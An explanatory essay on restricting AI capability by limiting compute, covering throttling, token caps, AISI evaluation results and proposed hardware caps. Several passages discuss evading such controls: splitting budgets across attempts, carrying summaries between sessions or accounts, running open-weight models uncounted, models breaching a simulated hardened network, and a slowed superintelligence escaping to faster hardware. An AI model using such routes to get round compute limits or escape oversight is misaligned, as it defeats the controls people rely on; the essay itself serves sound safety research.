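# Limiting AI capability through compute: spare capacity, throttling and temporary self-reduction

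## Why build an AI with compute that can be taken away

An AI system's capability depends partly on how much computation, or compute, it may use. Restricting compute can make the system safer because it may then be unable to carry out some harmful plans, whether they come from a malicious user or from its own faulty goals. Operators can restrict compute permanently before the system runs, or they can let it run at full strength, reduce its compute when something looks wrong, and restore it afterwards. A temporary cut is only attractive if the system can spare the compute it loses, which raises the question of whether designers should give it more than it needs.

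Most of these systems are large language models, networks of numerical settings (parameters) that read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the computation developers use to create a model by adjusting its parameters on vast amounts of text. Training a highly capable system takes thousands of specialised chips working together, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses while it answers or acts. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, or 1.4 quadrillion for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Operators can limit inference compute with a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task.

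Nobody can take training compute back from a finished model, because its results are already in the parameters. But someone has to supply inference compute for as long as the model runs, and that supplier can stop. Compute is also much easier to measure than a system's intentions. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human emphasizes that the most capable systems need large amounts of compute both in training and in use, and that auditors can measure it with little ambiguity once good rules exist.

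Capability here means what a system can achieve under stated conditions, including its compute. The same model is effectively two different systems when given a budget of 1,000 tokens and a budget of a million. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) count both output quality and speed, in tokens per unit of time, as part of capability. When the hardware slows down, either the same answers come much later, which gives people time to investigate, or a weaker model takes over to keep up the pace and may be unable to complete the harmful task at all.

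### From stunting to artificial stupidity

An early version of the idea appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far outperform people. Bostrom divided the ways of controlling such a machine into those that shape its goals and those that limit what it can do. One of the limits is stunting. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the examples of running the AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory, or restricting the data it can process.

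Bostrom noted that an AI stunted too much is just more dumb software, while one stunted too little can find a way around the handicap. The discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, describes the problem more exactly as making an AI that is useful but cannot improve itself out of its owners' control. Restricting data has a further weakness, because an AI can infer new facts from the ones it has. One allowed to read only about peptide chemistry could still infer a good deal about the wider world. An AI cannot gain compute by inference in the same way, which is an advantage of restricting compute, although a clever system can make up for some missing compute with better methods.

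Bostrom's stunting is an ongoing limit on the machine, but one reader in the same discussion suggested something closer to a temporary cut. A monitor would watch for forbidden subjects and, on finding one, throttle the AI's processing almost to zero for a limited time, which the reader compared to unconsciousness. The reader didn't offer a design for this.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) put numbers on the proposal in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) By "artificial stupidity" they mean deliberately limiting a machine so that its ability at a task matches a human's. Game programmers already did this, giving computer opponents bad aim so that human players could win. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to do the same for safety, and reviewed estimates of human limits to find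 ones to copy.

| Resource | Human limit, as estimated | What Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10^15 bits | About 10^7 bits; anything over 10 gigabytes is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers into long-term storage |
| Processing delay | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | An artificial delay that depends on the type and complexity of the input |
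| Operations per second | At most 10^17 | No more than a human performs, though this alone is insufficient |
| Clock speed | About 200 cycles a second at a neuron's peak, against 2 billion for a processor | No figure; copying the brain's rhythm of about 10 a second is "not relevant" |

The low storage figure comes from a 1950 estimate by Alan Turing. The 10-gigabyte limit is based on the size of English Wikipedia, which was about 12 gigabytes as compressed text at the time. The reasoning was that an AI holding all of Wikipedia would have an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge permanently at hand. The limit no longer prevents this, because a language model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes, and models of that size answer questions on most of the subjects an encyclopedia covers.

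The limit on operations is looser still. At 10^17 operations per second, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could produce roughly 700,000 tokens per second, while a person speaks three or four words in that time. Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not rely on this limit, since they expected the storage and memory limits to constrain the AI long before it did. They also explained that no such figure can be trusted, because evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and nothing guarantees that it computes efficiently. A machine might therefore do far more with the same number of operations. For example, chess programs running on ordinary phones beat the best human players.

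They also conceded that an AI on limited hardware could think at human speed and still think better than any human. So they added limits in software: the AI must not rewrite its own code or buy computing power online, and it should have some human biases built in, such as the planning fallacy, so that it would botch a plan to take over. The biases look like the weakest part of the scheme, because they would also make the AI plan badly for its owners, and the paper itself advises caution here. A shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), keeps the hardware limits and the concession but leaves out the biases.

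One limitation they listed in 2018 is that it may be impossible to build a system that shows general intelligence under such heavy constraints. Bostrom raised the same difficulty.

### What a compute limit can reach

The concession about thinking better relies on Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

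Compute limits affect these unevenly. Speed falls in proportion to compute, so a machine that runs half as many operations per second takes twice as long. A collective shrinks too, because every copy of a model needs chips to run on, but how much this matters depends on the job. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, uses the example of looking up a fact. Someone working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. By the same reasoning, switching off nine copies out of ten greatly slows work that can be split into parts but has little effect on work that can't.

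Cutting compute limits a system's speed more reliably than the quality of its thinking. If a system can see a flaw in a bank's software that no human expert would find, slowing it down only delays the discovery. Language models are a partial exception because they often reach better answers by writing out longer reasoning, so a smaller token budget can reduce quality as well as speed. But two models of the same size, running at the same speed, can still differ greatly in what they solve because one had better training, and cutting inference compute doesn't undo that training. Bostrom also thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A slow, brilliant machine might design a fast one, so a limit has to cover what the machine makes as well as the machine itself.

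Not everyone accepts that quality is separate from speed and memory. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) contrasts artificial stupidity with a rival view, based on the work of the physicist David Deutsch, that a superintelligence could differ from people only in speed and memory. Although compute limits restrict exactly those two things, the rival view does not imply that they would keep such a system under control. It distinguishes systems by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations, and it holds that a machine that could do so would be unpredictable in principle and beyond control at any speed. Even if Deutsch is right about minds in general, operators still face models that get unequal results from equal compute.

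### The usable range

Suppose a system has 100 units of inference compute and its present task needs 20. The other 80 are spare capacity, which its operators can withdraw without stopping the work. If the system had only 20 units, any cut would stop the work, and its operators would have to choose between leaving the system alone and doing without it.

Whether withdrawing them prevents any harm is a separate matter. Write *T* for the least compute at which the system can do its task, *H* for the least at which it can do the harm, and *C* for the cap. The cap succeeds when

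*T* ≤ *C* < *H*

and the compute levels that satisfy this make up the usable range. If the harm needs 60 units, any cap from 20 up to just under 60 will do. A cut of 80 units lands on the bottom edge, with nothing left over if the task turns out harder than expected; a cut of 50 leaves some margin on both sides. If the harm needs only 15 units, there is no usable range, and no amount of spare capacity will create one.

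Real thresholds are less sharp than this because success rates rise gradually with compute. *T* is therefore the level at which the system does its task reliably enough, and *H* the level at which its chance of doing harm becomes too high to accept. A task usually has to go right nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success and can keep trying. A 5 per cent chance per attempt grows to about 40 per cent over ten independent attempts, so a cap that applies to each attempt separately can be nominally below *H* and still allow the harm. If there are several harms to prevent and several tasks to preserve, the range runs from the highest *T* to the lowest *H*, so adding a harm or a task can narrow it but never widen it.

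*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, seems to be the fullest discussion of whether there is usually a range in which an AI is able enough to deliver large benefits but too weak to cause a catastrophe. The essay calls this range the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" and gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system already inside it. But it presents the zone's general existence as a conjecture and lists it among its open questions. It also names high-risk domains, including medical research and safety-critical software, where the abilities that do good are hard to separate from those that do damage.

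Compute is a poor tool for limiting some abilities without limiting others. Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability, in which the safe systems have uneven profiles, such as being strong in chemistry and weak in persuasion. Turning compute down moves a system along a single line through that space, lowering most of its abilities together, and the line may miss the region of safe systems altogether. *Limited AGI*, a short encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky from 2017, had already described the underlying obstacle. A general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so designers cannot simply build the two at different strengths. Yudkowsky still thought limitation was worth pursuing, because an AI with a task of limited scope may need only limited powers to complete it, and because not running a dangerous search is safer than running it and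 relying on it to return the right answer.

Limiting compute is therefore most promising when the useful task needs little compute and the harm to be prevented needs a lot. Sorting a company's incoming mail, for example, seems to need much less compute than planning and carrying out a long intrusion into its network. Repairing flaws in programs seems to be a poor candidate, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

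### For and against spare capacity

No paper seems to argue that designers should, for safety, give a system more compute than it needs so that operators can withdraw some of it. Existing proposals cover only the withdrawal. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, lists shrinking a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, among the measures a developer might use after release. Ma and Forzani come closest, proposing a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it only when needed. Their reasons for throttling apply quite well to spare capacity too. A permanent limit on the chip gives up the benefits of the strongest models. A complete shutdown disrupts every other job on the same hardware, which is hard to justify when nobody is sure that anything is wrong. Throttling lets operators respond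 in proportion to their suspicion.

In the small example, the operators of the 100-unit system can act on a weak suspicion because they lose little by acting. The operators of the 20-unit system will hesitate because any action ends the work.

One obvious objection is that spare capacity is extra capability whenever the throttle is open. In its reduced mode, the 100-unit system has 20 units, the same as the other system has all the time, so if 60 units are enough for the harm, only the larger system could ever cause it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises a related worry about AI development as a whole. It uses "overhang" for the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, and it counts overhang as bad for safety because it leads to faster progress. That argument is mainly about training compute, but a system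 with 80 idle units is in a similar position on a small scale, because changing one setting, whether by mistake or through an intrusion, multiplies its compute by five.

Throttling must also take effect quickly enough to interrupt the AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, requires that people or monitors detect and interrupt any safety-relevant action faster than the AI can carry it out. They have less time to do this when the AI is running at full compute.

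The usual reply to this objection would be that the extra compute is already there. A general-purpose assistant needs enough compute for its hardest requests, and most requests are easier, so it has spare capacity for much of the day. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how such services work, and there seem to be no published measurements of their spare capacity by task. The reply also applies only to some systems. A program that only reads invoices doesn't need compute for harder tasks, so its owner should buy only the 20 units. On balance, the objection is a sound argument against adding compute for safety's sake. It does not rule out the more modest proposal that, where a system already has more compute than its present task needs, operators should measure how much the task needs and keep the ability to reduce compute to that level.

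Eighty idle units make up four-fifths of the hardware bill, so a company will be tempted to use them for something else, and then they are no longer spare. Occasional cuts are far cheaper. In response to the complaint that expensive safety measures lose out in the market, the essay *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that a measure that multiplies costs a hundredfold adds only about 10 per cent overall if it applies to one action in a thousand. A throttle that closes for one hour in a thousand gives up less than a thousandth of the system's compute. Competition is still a concern, because a less careful developer can overtake a restricted system with an unrestricted one. The guide *Superintelligence 13* raises this problem for capability limits in general, but adds that it may be too pessimistic, since a limited AI could be useful enough to help reach a more stable situation.

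### What "without losing function" means

The claim that a system can give up compute without losing function can mean three things, and it can be true of a system in one sense but false in the other two.

In the plainest sense, a system keeps its function if it still does its present task. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might be moving a hospital's patient records from an old database to a new one when its operators cut its compute from 100 units to 20. If the records keep arriving, correct and complete, the agent has kept its function in this sense, even if the job now takes all night.

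Function can also mean safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, reporting errors honestly and obeying a stop command. Suppose the operators cut compute by shrinking the context window, and the instruction never to delete the old records came at the start of a long conversation. The agent may still copy records perfectly well after losing access to that instruction. Safety behaviour therefore has its own compute requirement. If it needs *S* units, the usable range starts at the larger of *T* and *S*, and an operator who has tested only the task does not know where that is.

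Returning the 80 units is the easy part of restoring the agent to full capacity. The agent also has to know which records it had moved, and the hospital has to know what the agent did in the meantime. Resetting the session, another of the measures in *Deployment Corrections*, would leave the model intact but erase its record of where it was in the work. If other departments have come to rely on the agent running at full speed, its operators may also find the next cut too disruptive to make. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats the corresponding problem for shutdown and rollback as a reason to halt. If dependencies prevent either one, operators must restore the ability to do it before the AI takes any further safety-relevant action.

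## What an AI loses when it gets fewer tokens or less speed

A usable range exists only if the useful task needs less compute than the harm does. Until recently, few studies had measured either amount, because evaluators usually gave a model one modest budget and reported one score. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have now measured how scores change with the budget, because they worried that small budgets hide what a model can do. An operator can also use their results to estimate what a model loses with fewer tokens.

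### How success grows with the token budget

The broadest of these studies, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two, which test hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results on an overlapping group of models.

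Each model made five separate attempts at every task. Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on the expert questions to 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised its work and continued from the summary. On the five main benchmarks, it could also submit multiple answers, and the researchers ran every task with and without feedback on whether each answer was right.

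They present the results as a cumulative success curve, which gives the average score at every budget up to the largest one tested. Suppose there are *N* attempts. Attempt *i* ends with a best score of *s*ᵢ, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and it first reaches that score after *k*ᵢ tokens. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

*P*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (the sum of *s*ᵢ over all attempts with *k*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

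Suppose three out of five attempts succeed, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens. The success rate is zero for budgets below 1 million tokens, 20 per cent from 1 million, 40 per cent from 4 million and 60 per cent from 9 million. It stays at 60 per cent for any larger budget.

The curve's value at 4 million tokens is a good estimate of how capable the model would be under a 4-million-token cap, provided it worked the same way. A model told it had only 4 million tokens might skip some checking and finish sooner, so the curve can overstate how much a cap would reduce capability. The scoring has the opposite bias, because it counts any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

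The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that evaluators usually allow to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. The last column divides this gain by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 problems in advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
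| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The HealthBench result is the most encouraging one for limiting compute. A model with a budget of 10 million tokens could lose more than 99 per cent of it and still give medical answers that score almost as well. This is about the closest available evidence to a direct measurement of spare capacity, although it comes from a test rather than a working service.

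The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is also 0.3 points, but it is much less informative because the large budget there is less than double the usual one. The small gain on TerminalBench is also misleading, because the budget rose by little more than a third and all six models were still improving when it ran out. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is based on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra problems solved, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain.

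All of these gains are measured from the usual budget, but a throttle would often go below it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article about the same research, starts from a lower budget and reports that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. A cap of 1 million tokens would therefore make a programming assistant significantly less capable but have almost no effect on a medical one.

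AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, a token cap would weaken hacking much more than it would weaken medical advice, which would suit the operator of a medical assistant. It would also weaken ordinary programming, which relies on the same kind of checking. These scores do not measure safety behaviour.

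### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models generally get more out of a large budget, especially on hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from each company and counted a task as solved if at least two of a model's five attempts succeeded. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed the comparison. On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the improvement was clearly larger for the harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

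A cap therefore reduces a new model's capability more than an old one's. But the new model may still be more dangerous under the cap, because on four of the six benchmarks, including the hacking puzzles, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. *H*, the least compute at which the harm becomes possible, falls as models improve, so an operator who measured it last year has to measure it again.

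AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. On AISI's hacking puzzles, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so cutting the tokens by 95 per cent removes about 12 hours. AISI also found that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so at that rate new models would recover the lost hours under the same cap in just over a year.

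The tokens a task needs also depend on how long it is. AISI took 78 of its own hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, and found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*α*

where *c* is a constant and *α* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *α* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and halving the cap halves the longest task the model can finish. If *α* is 0.7, the longer task needs only 1.6 times the tokens, and halving the cap cuts the longest task to about 37 per cent of what it was.

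AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These are best treated as very rough, because they rise faster than the formula allows. Even with *α* at 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

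Still, the relationship matters for safety because it means a cap blocks the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 1 million tokens would have been more than enough for questions that take a person a few minutes. But a cap that blocks a 20-hour attack would also block legitimate engineering work of the same length.

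### What a token cap does to an attacker

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that success in its hacking tests rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate the danger of testing at small budgets, the article describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million.

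Those two points are enough to estimate the effect of any cap in between. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or 4.64 doublings. Dividing the 25-point gain by 4.64 gives about 5.4 points per doubling. With the budget *B* in millions of tokens, the success rate in per cent is

5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B*/2)

Halving the token budget from 50 million to 25 million lowers the attacker's success rate by only 5.4 points. A cap of 10 million, which removes four-fifths of the tokens, leaves a success rate of about 17 per cent, more than half of the original rate. To get the rate back down to 5 per cent, the operator has to remove 96 per cent of the tokens.

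Small cuts therefore do little to reduce harms that follow this pattern, and little damage to useful tasks that follow it. Limiting tokens is more promising when the useful task has already levelled off, as medical conversations had by 16,000 tokens, because the operator can then cut very deeply. The formula shouldn't be used much below 2 million tokens, where it soon gives negative success rates.

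### Why a cap on each attempt is not enough

Someone with 50 million tokens can use them serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, across several shorter ones. A long attempt lets the model explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has learned. Separate attempts give it several chances to start with a good approach. A cap on tokens per attempt limits how long each attempt can run, but not how many attempts the model gets.

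In the example, five attempts at 10 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt at 50 million. If each has a 17 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 per cent, twice the success rate of the single long attempt. The chance of at least one success rises to about 84 per cent after ten attempts and approaches certainty if there is no limit on attempts.

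Real attempts are not independent in this way. A 17 per cent average could mean that the model has a 17 per cent chance at every task, or that it always solves 17 per cent of the tasks and never solves the others. In the second case, trying again achieves nothing. Most sets of tasks probably lie between the two, so the operator has to know how much retrying raises the chance of causing the particular harm.

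McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that had a benchmark's whole token budget with ten attempts that had a tenth of it each, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Averaged across the models, the ten short attempts did better on all five main benchmarks. They solved 61 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, against 42 per cent for the single long attempt. On TerminalBench the figures were 72 and 66 per cent. The differences on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro were under three percentage points.

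So a cap that cut each attempt to a tenth without limiting the number of attempts would have prevented nothing on these tests. The comparison assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. A hacker with ten candidate passwords can do that by trying them, but a patient with ten different medical answers can't easily do it.

Splitting a token budget into short attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget ten ways helped only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro only above about 23 million. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A cap on each attempt therefore limits models most on long, connected tasks such as The Last Ones, where a model that stops at 10 million tokens has not come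 close to finishing, however often it restarts.

Even then, an attacker may be able to continue from where a capped attempt stopped. The models in these tests kept going by summarising their own work, and a user could save such a summary and paste it into a new session. Three capped attempts of 10 million tokens would then be close to one attempt of 30 million. To prevent this, an operator has to count tokens across all of a user's sessions, but a user with several accounts can get around that.

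### A hardened network for $168

A result AISI published in December 2026 shows how little a determined attacker now has to spend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

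The models started with a network connection but no login details. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the research department's main administrator account without help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

A strict cap of 10 million tokens on the whole job would have stopped the typical run, which used 73.1 million, long before it succeeded. But the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost only about $50, or around 22 million tokens at the same price per token. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million for a single problem on SWE-Bench Pro, so a cap that stopped the fastest run without restricting ordinary software work would have to fall between 16 and 22 million. This comparison is rough because it involves different models, but it suggests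 that the usable range for a programming agent is very narrow. For a medical assistant, the highest usable cap is still more than a thousand times the lowest.

A limit on spending would be weaker than a limit on tokens, because almost any attacker can afford $168 and prices vary widely between models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt on an AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is also open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own chips, where no provider counts the tokens.

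AISI's test was easier than a real attack in some important respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, better software around the model or help from a person could reduce the tokens an attack needs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more compute or a different set-up. A failure shows only that the budget was too small for that model on those attempts.

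GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as its successor, but it broke into the network in every run it finished. Its slowness did not stop it because nothing on the network changed while it worked.

### Leong's slowed superintelligence

Some people have nevertheless proposed slowness itself as a safety measure. In *Slowed ASI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Leong suggested running an artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a kind of computer that could never be fast. Building on Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, Leong treated total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents. If that is right, developers could raise the quality and lower the speed, and people would have time to check each step. Leong's example was a plant that works out a theory as good as Einstein's relativity but takes 30 or 40 years to do it.

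Leong's post suggests computing with DNA, enzymes or other chemical reactions, which have a natural speed limit. Leong did not think slowing down an ordinary processor would be enough, because even old pocket calculators multiply faster than any person, and better methods might one day let an advanced model run on a 1980s computer. Developers would train the system on fast hardware first, then move it to the chemical computer.

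The multiplication is only an intuition, since nobody has units for the quality of thinking. It also implies that more agents can make up for lower speed, so the number of copies would need a limit too. Slowing a model down is easy to simulate on ordinary hardware by making it wait before each response, and Leong tried this with a game later in 2024.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Leong used an existing program that turns the state of the game into text, sends it to a language model and carries out the list of actions the model returns. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old at the time. It took an average of 6.153 seconds to respond, and Leong added delays in multiples of that.

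The program's creators had earlier reported 11 wins in 20 games against the game's built-in level 5 opponent, but the game paused while the model thought. Leong was testing the effect of slowness, so the game had to keep running. Without the pauses, the model no longer won any games at level 5, even with no added delay. Leong therefore switched to level 1, the "Very Easy" opponent, and ran ten games at each setting.

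| Added delay (seconds) | Total response time (seconds) | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 6.2 | 12.3 | 10 |
| 12.3 | 18.5 | 9 |
| 18.5 | 24.6 | 7 |
| 24.6 | 30.8 | 2 |
| 30.8 | 36.9 | 0 |

The model coped with the shorter delays partly because the program kept working through the last list of actions while waiting for the next. With longer delays, the model still described the attack on its base correctly and ordered sensible defences, but the orders arrived too late. Ten games per setting are too few to identify the exact delay at which it began to fail, but the fall from ten wins to none is too large to be chance.

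Gwern, an independent writer and researcher, objected that the test makes slowed systems look weaker than they are, because GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A player that knew it could act only twice a minute would rely on defences that fire without orders and would concentrate on its economy and overall strategy. Gwern compared the experiment to taking the queen away from a chess program that had never practised without one. The danger is that people see a slowed system playing badly, conclude that it is safe, and are then surprised by one that has adapted. Gwern recommended training simple players from scratch at many speeds and comparing them.

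Leong replied that a model able to reason at length might detect that it was too slow and change its strategy without further training. This seems plausible, but it supports Gwern's objection, because such a model would lose less from a delay than the table suggests, and today's leading models do reason at length. The same problem affects token budgets, since developers can train a model to work with fewer tokens.

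Leong also conceded that slow hardware alone would not contain a superintelligence, because given unlimited time it would find a way to escape and move to faster machines. Leong still defended the narrower claim that slowing a strong system might let weaker but faster ones supervise it properly within a fixed period. The StarCraft games do not test that claim, because the level 1 opponent was trying to beat the model, not supervise it. Leong suggested a more relevant experiment, in which a small, fast model checks the work of a larger, slower one.

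### Deadlines and patience

How much a slowdown matters depends mainly on whether the task has a deadline. In StarCraft the enemy keeps moving, so a good decision can be useless if it comes 30 seconds late. A fraudster's AI on a live phone call also has to reply quickly, because the victim will hang up if every reply takes a minute. Finding a flaw in a bank's software has no deadline unless someone is about to change the software.

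Defenders can sometimes create a deadline for an attack by monitoring their network. At a tenth of the speed, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would take more than six days. If nobody watches the network, the delay doesn't change the outcome. If staff review the logs every day and lock out anything suspicious, the slowed attack has to get through six reviews undetected, while the full-speed attack might finish before the first. Throttling would therefore be more useful if defenders followed the advice the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave after the test, which was to fix known flaws within hours and monitor continuously.

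When both the task and the harm have deadlines, the usable range becomes a range of speeds:

tokens for the task ÷ time allowed for it ≤ speed < tokens for the harm ÷ time before someone stops it

Suppose an agent has ten hours to do a job that needs 1 million tokens, so it must process at least 100,000 tokens an hour. Suppose also that an attack needs 73.1 million tokens and that defenders will catch it within 24 hours. Any speed below about 3 million tokens an hour is too slow for the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run averaged about 4.7 million an hour, so cutting its speed by 40 per cent would stop a typical attack and still leave the agent far more speed than its job needs.

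If the defenders check only once a month, the upper limit drops to about 100,000 tokens an hour and the usable range almost disappears. If they never check, any speed that lets the agent do its job also lets a patient attacker eventually succeed.

The calculation covers only one copy of the system. If an attack divides neatly into parts, ten copies running at a tenth of normal speed can finish it as quickly as one copy at full speed, so the limit has to apply to all copies together.

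## Limits on compute that are fixed in advance

A limit that has to cover every copy of a system works best when it applies to the hardware, which all the copies share. Most proposals for fixed caps limit the hardware. Someone, usually a government, sets the cap before the system runs, and it works even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. But whoever sets it has to guess *T* and *H* in advance for every system it covers.

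Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Some proposals cap the amount of computation, its speed, or both. Others cap the performance of each chip or the links between chips.

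| What the cap limits | What inspectors measure | Who would enforce it | What it aims to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | FLOP | A regulator, using developers' reports and data-centre records | The creation of models above some level of capability |
| Speed while running | FLOP/s across connected chips | A regulator, or a licence that the chips need to keep working | AI that works too fast or on too large a scale for people to supervise |
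| Chip performance | FLOP/s, memory speed and link speed of each chip | National export agencies | Large-scale training by particular countries or buyers |
| Links between chips | Number of connected chips, or data per second between them | Chip makers and data-centre inspectors | The assembly of clusters big enough for a large training run |

Most compute thresholds that governments have adopted trigger other duties rather than cap compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report data centres that had fast links between their chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, but it did not require them to stop. Proposals for actual caps come mainly from people who fear superintelligence. An early one was *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

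### Aguirre's two caps

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system runs. He chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than any model's training had used at the time, so the limit would block the next generation of models without banning existing ones. The rate limit equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each. A cluster running at that rate would reach the total compute limit in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

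Under the counting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a developer would have to count the compute spent on preparing data, on later fine-tuning, and on any larger model whose answers helped to train a smaller one. Without that last rule, a developer could train a huge model, pass its abilities to a small one and report only the compute used for the small one. Connected models would share a single limit on how fast they may compute. Companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters would need regularly renewed permission to keep running. An international agency would eventually take over this oversight.

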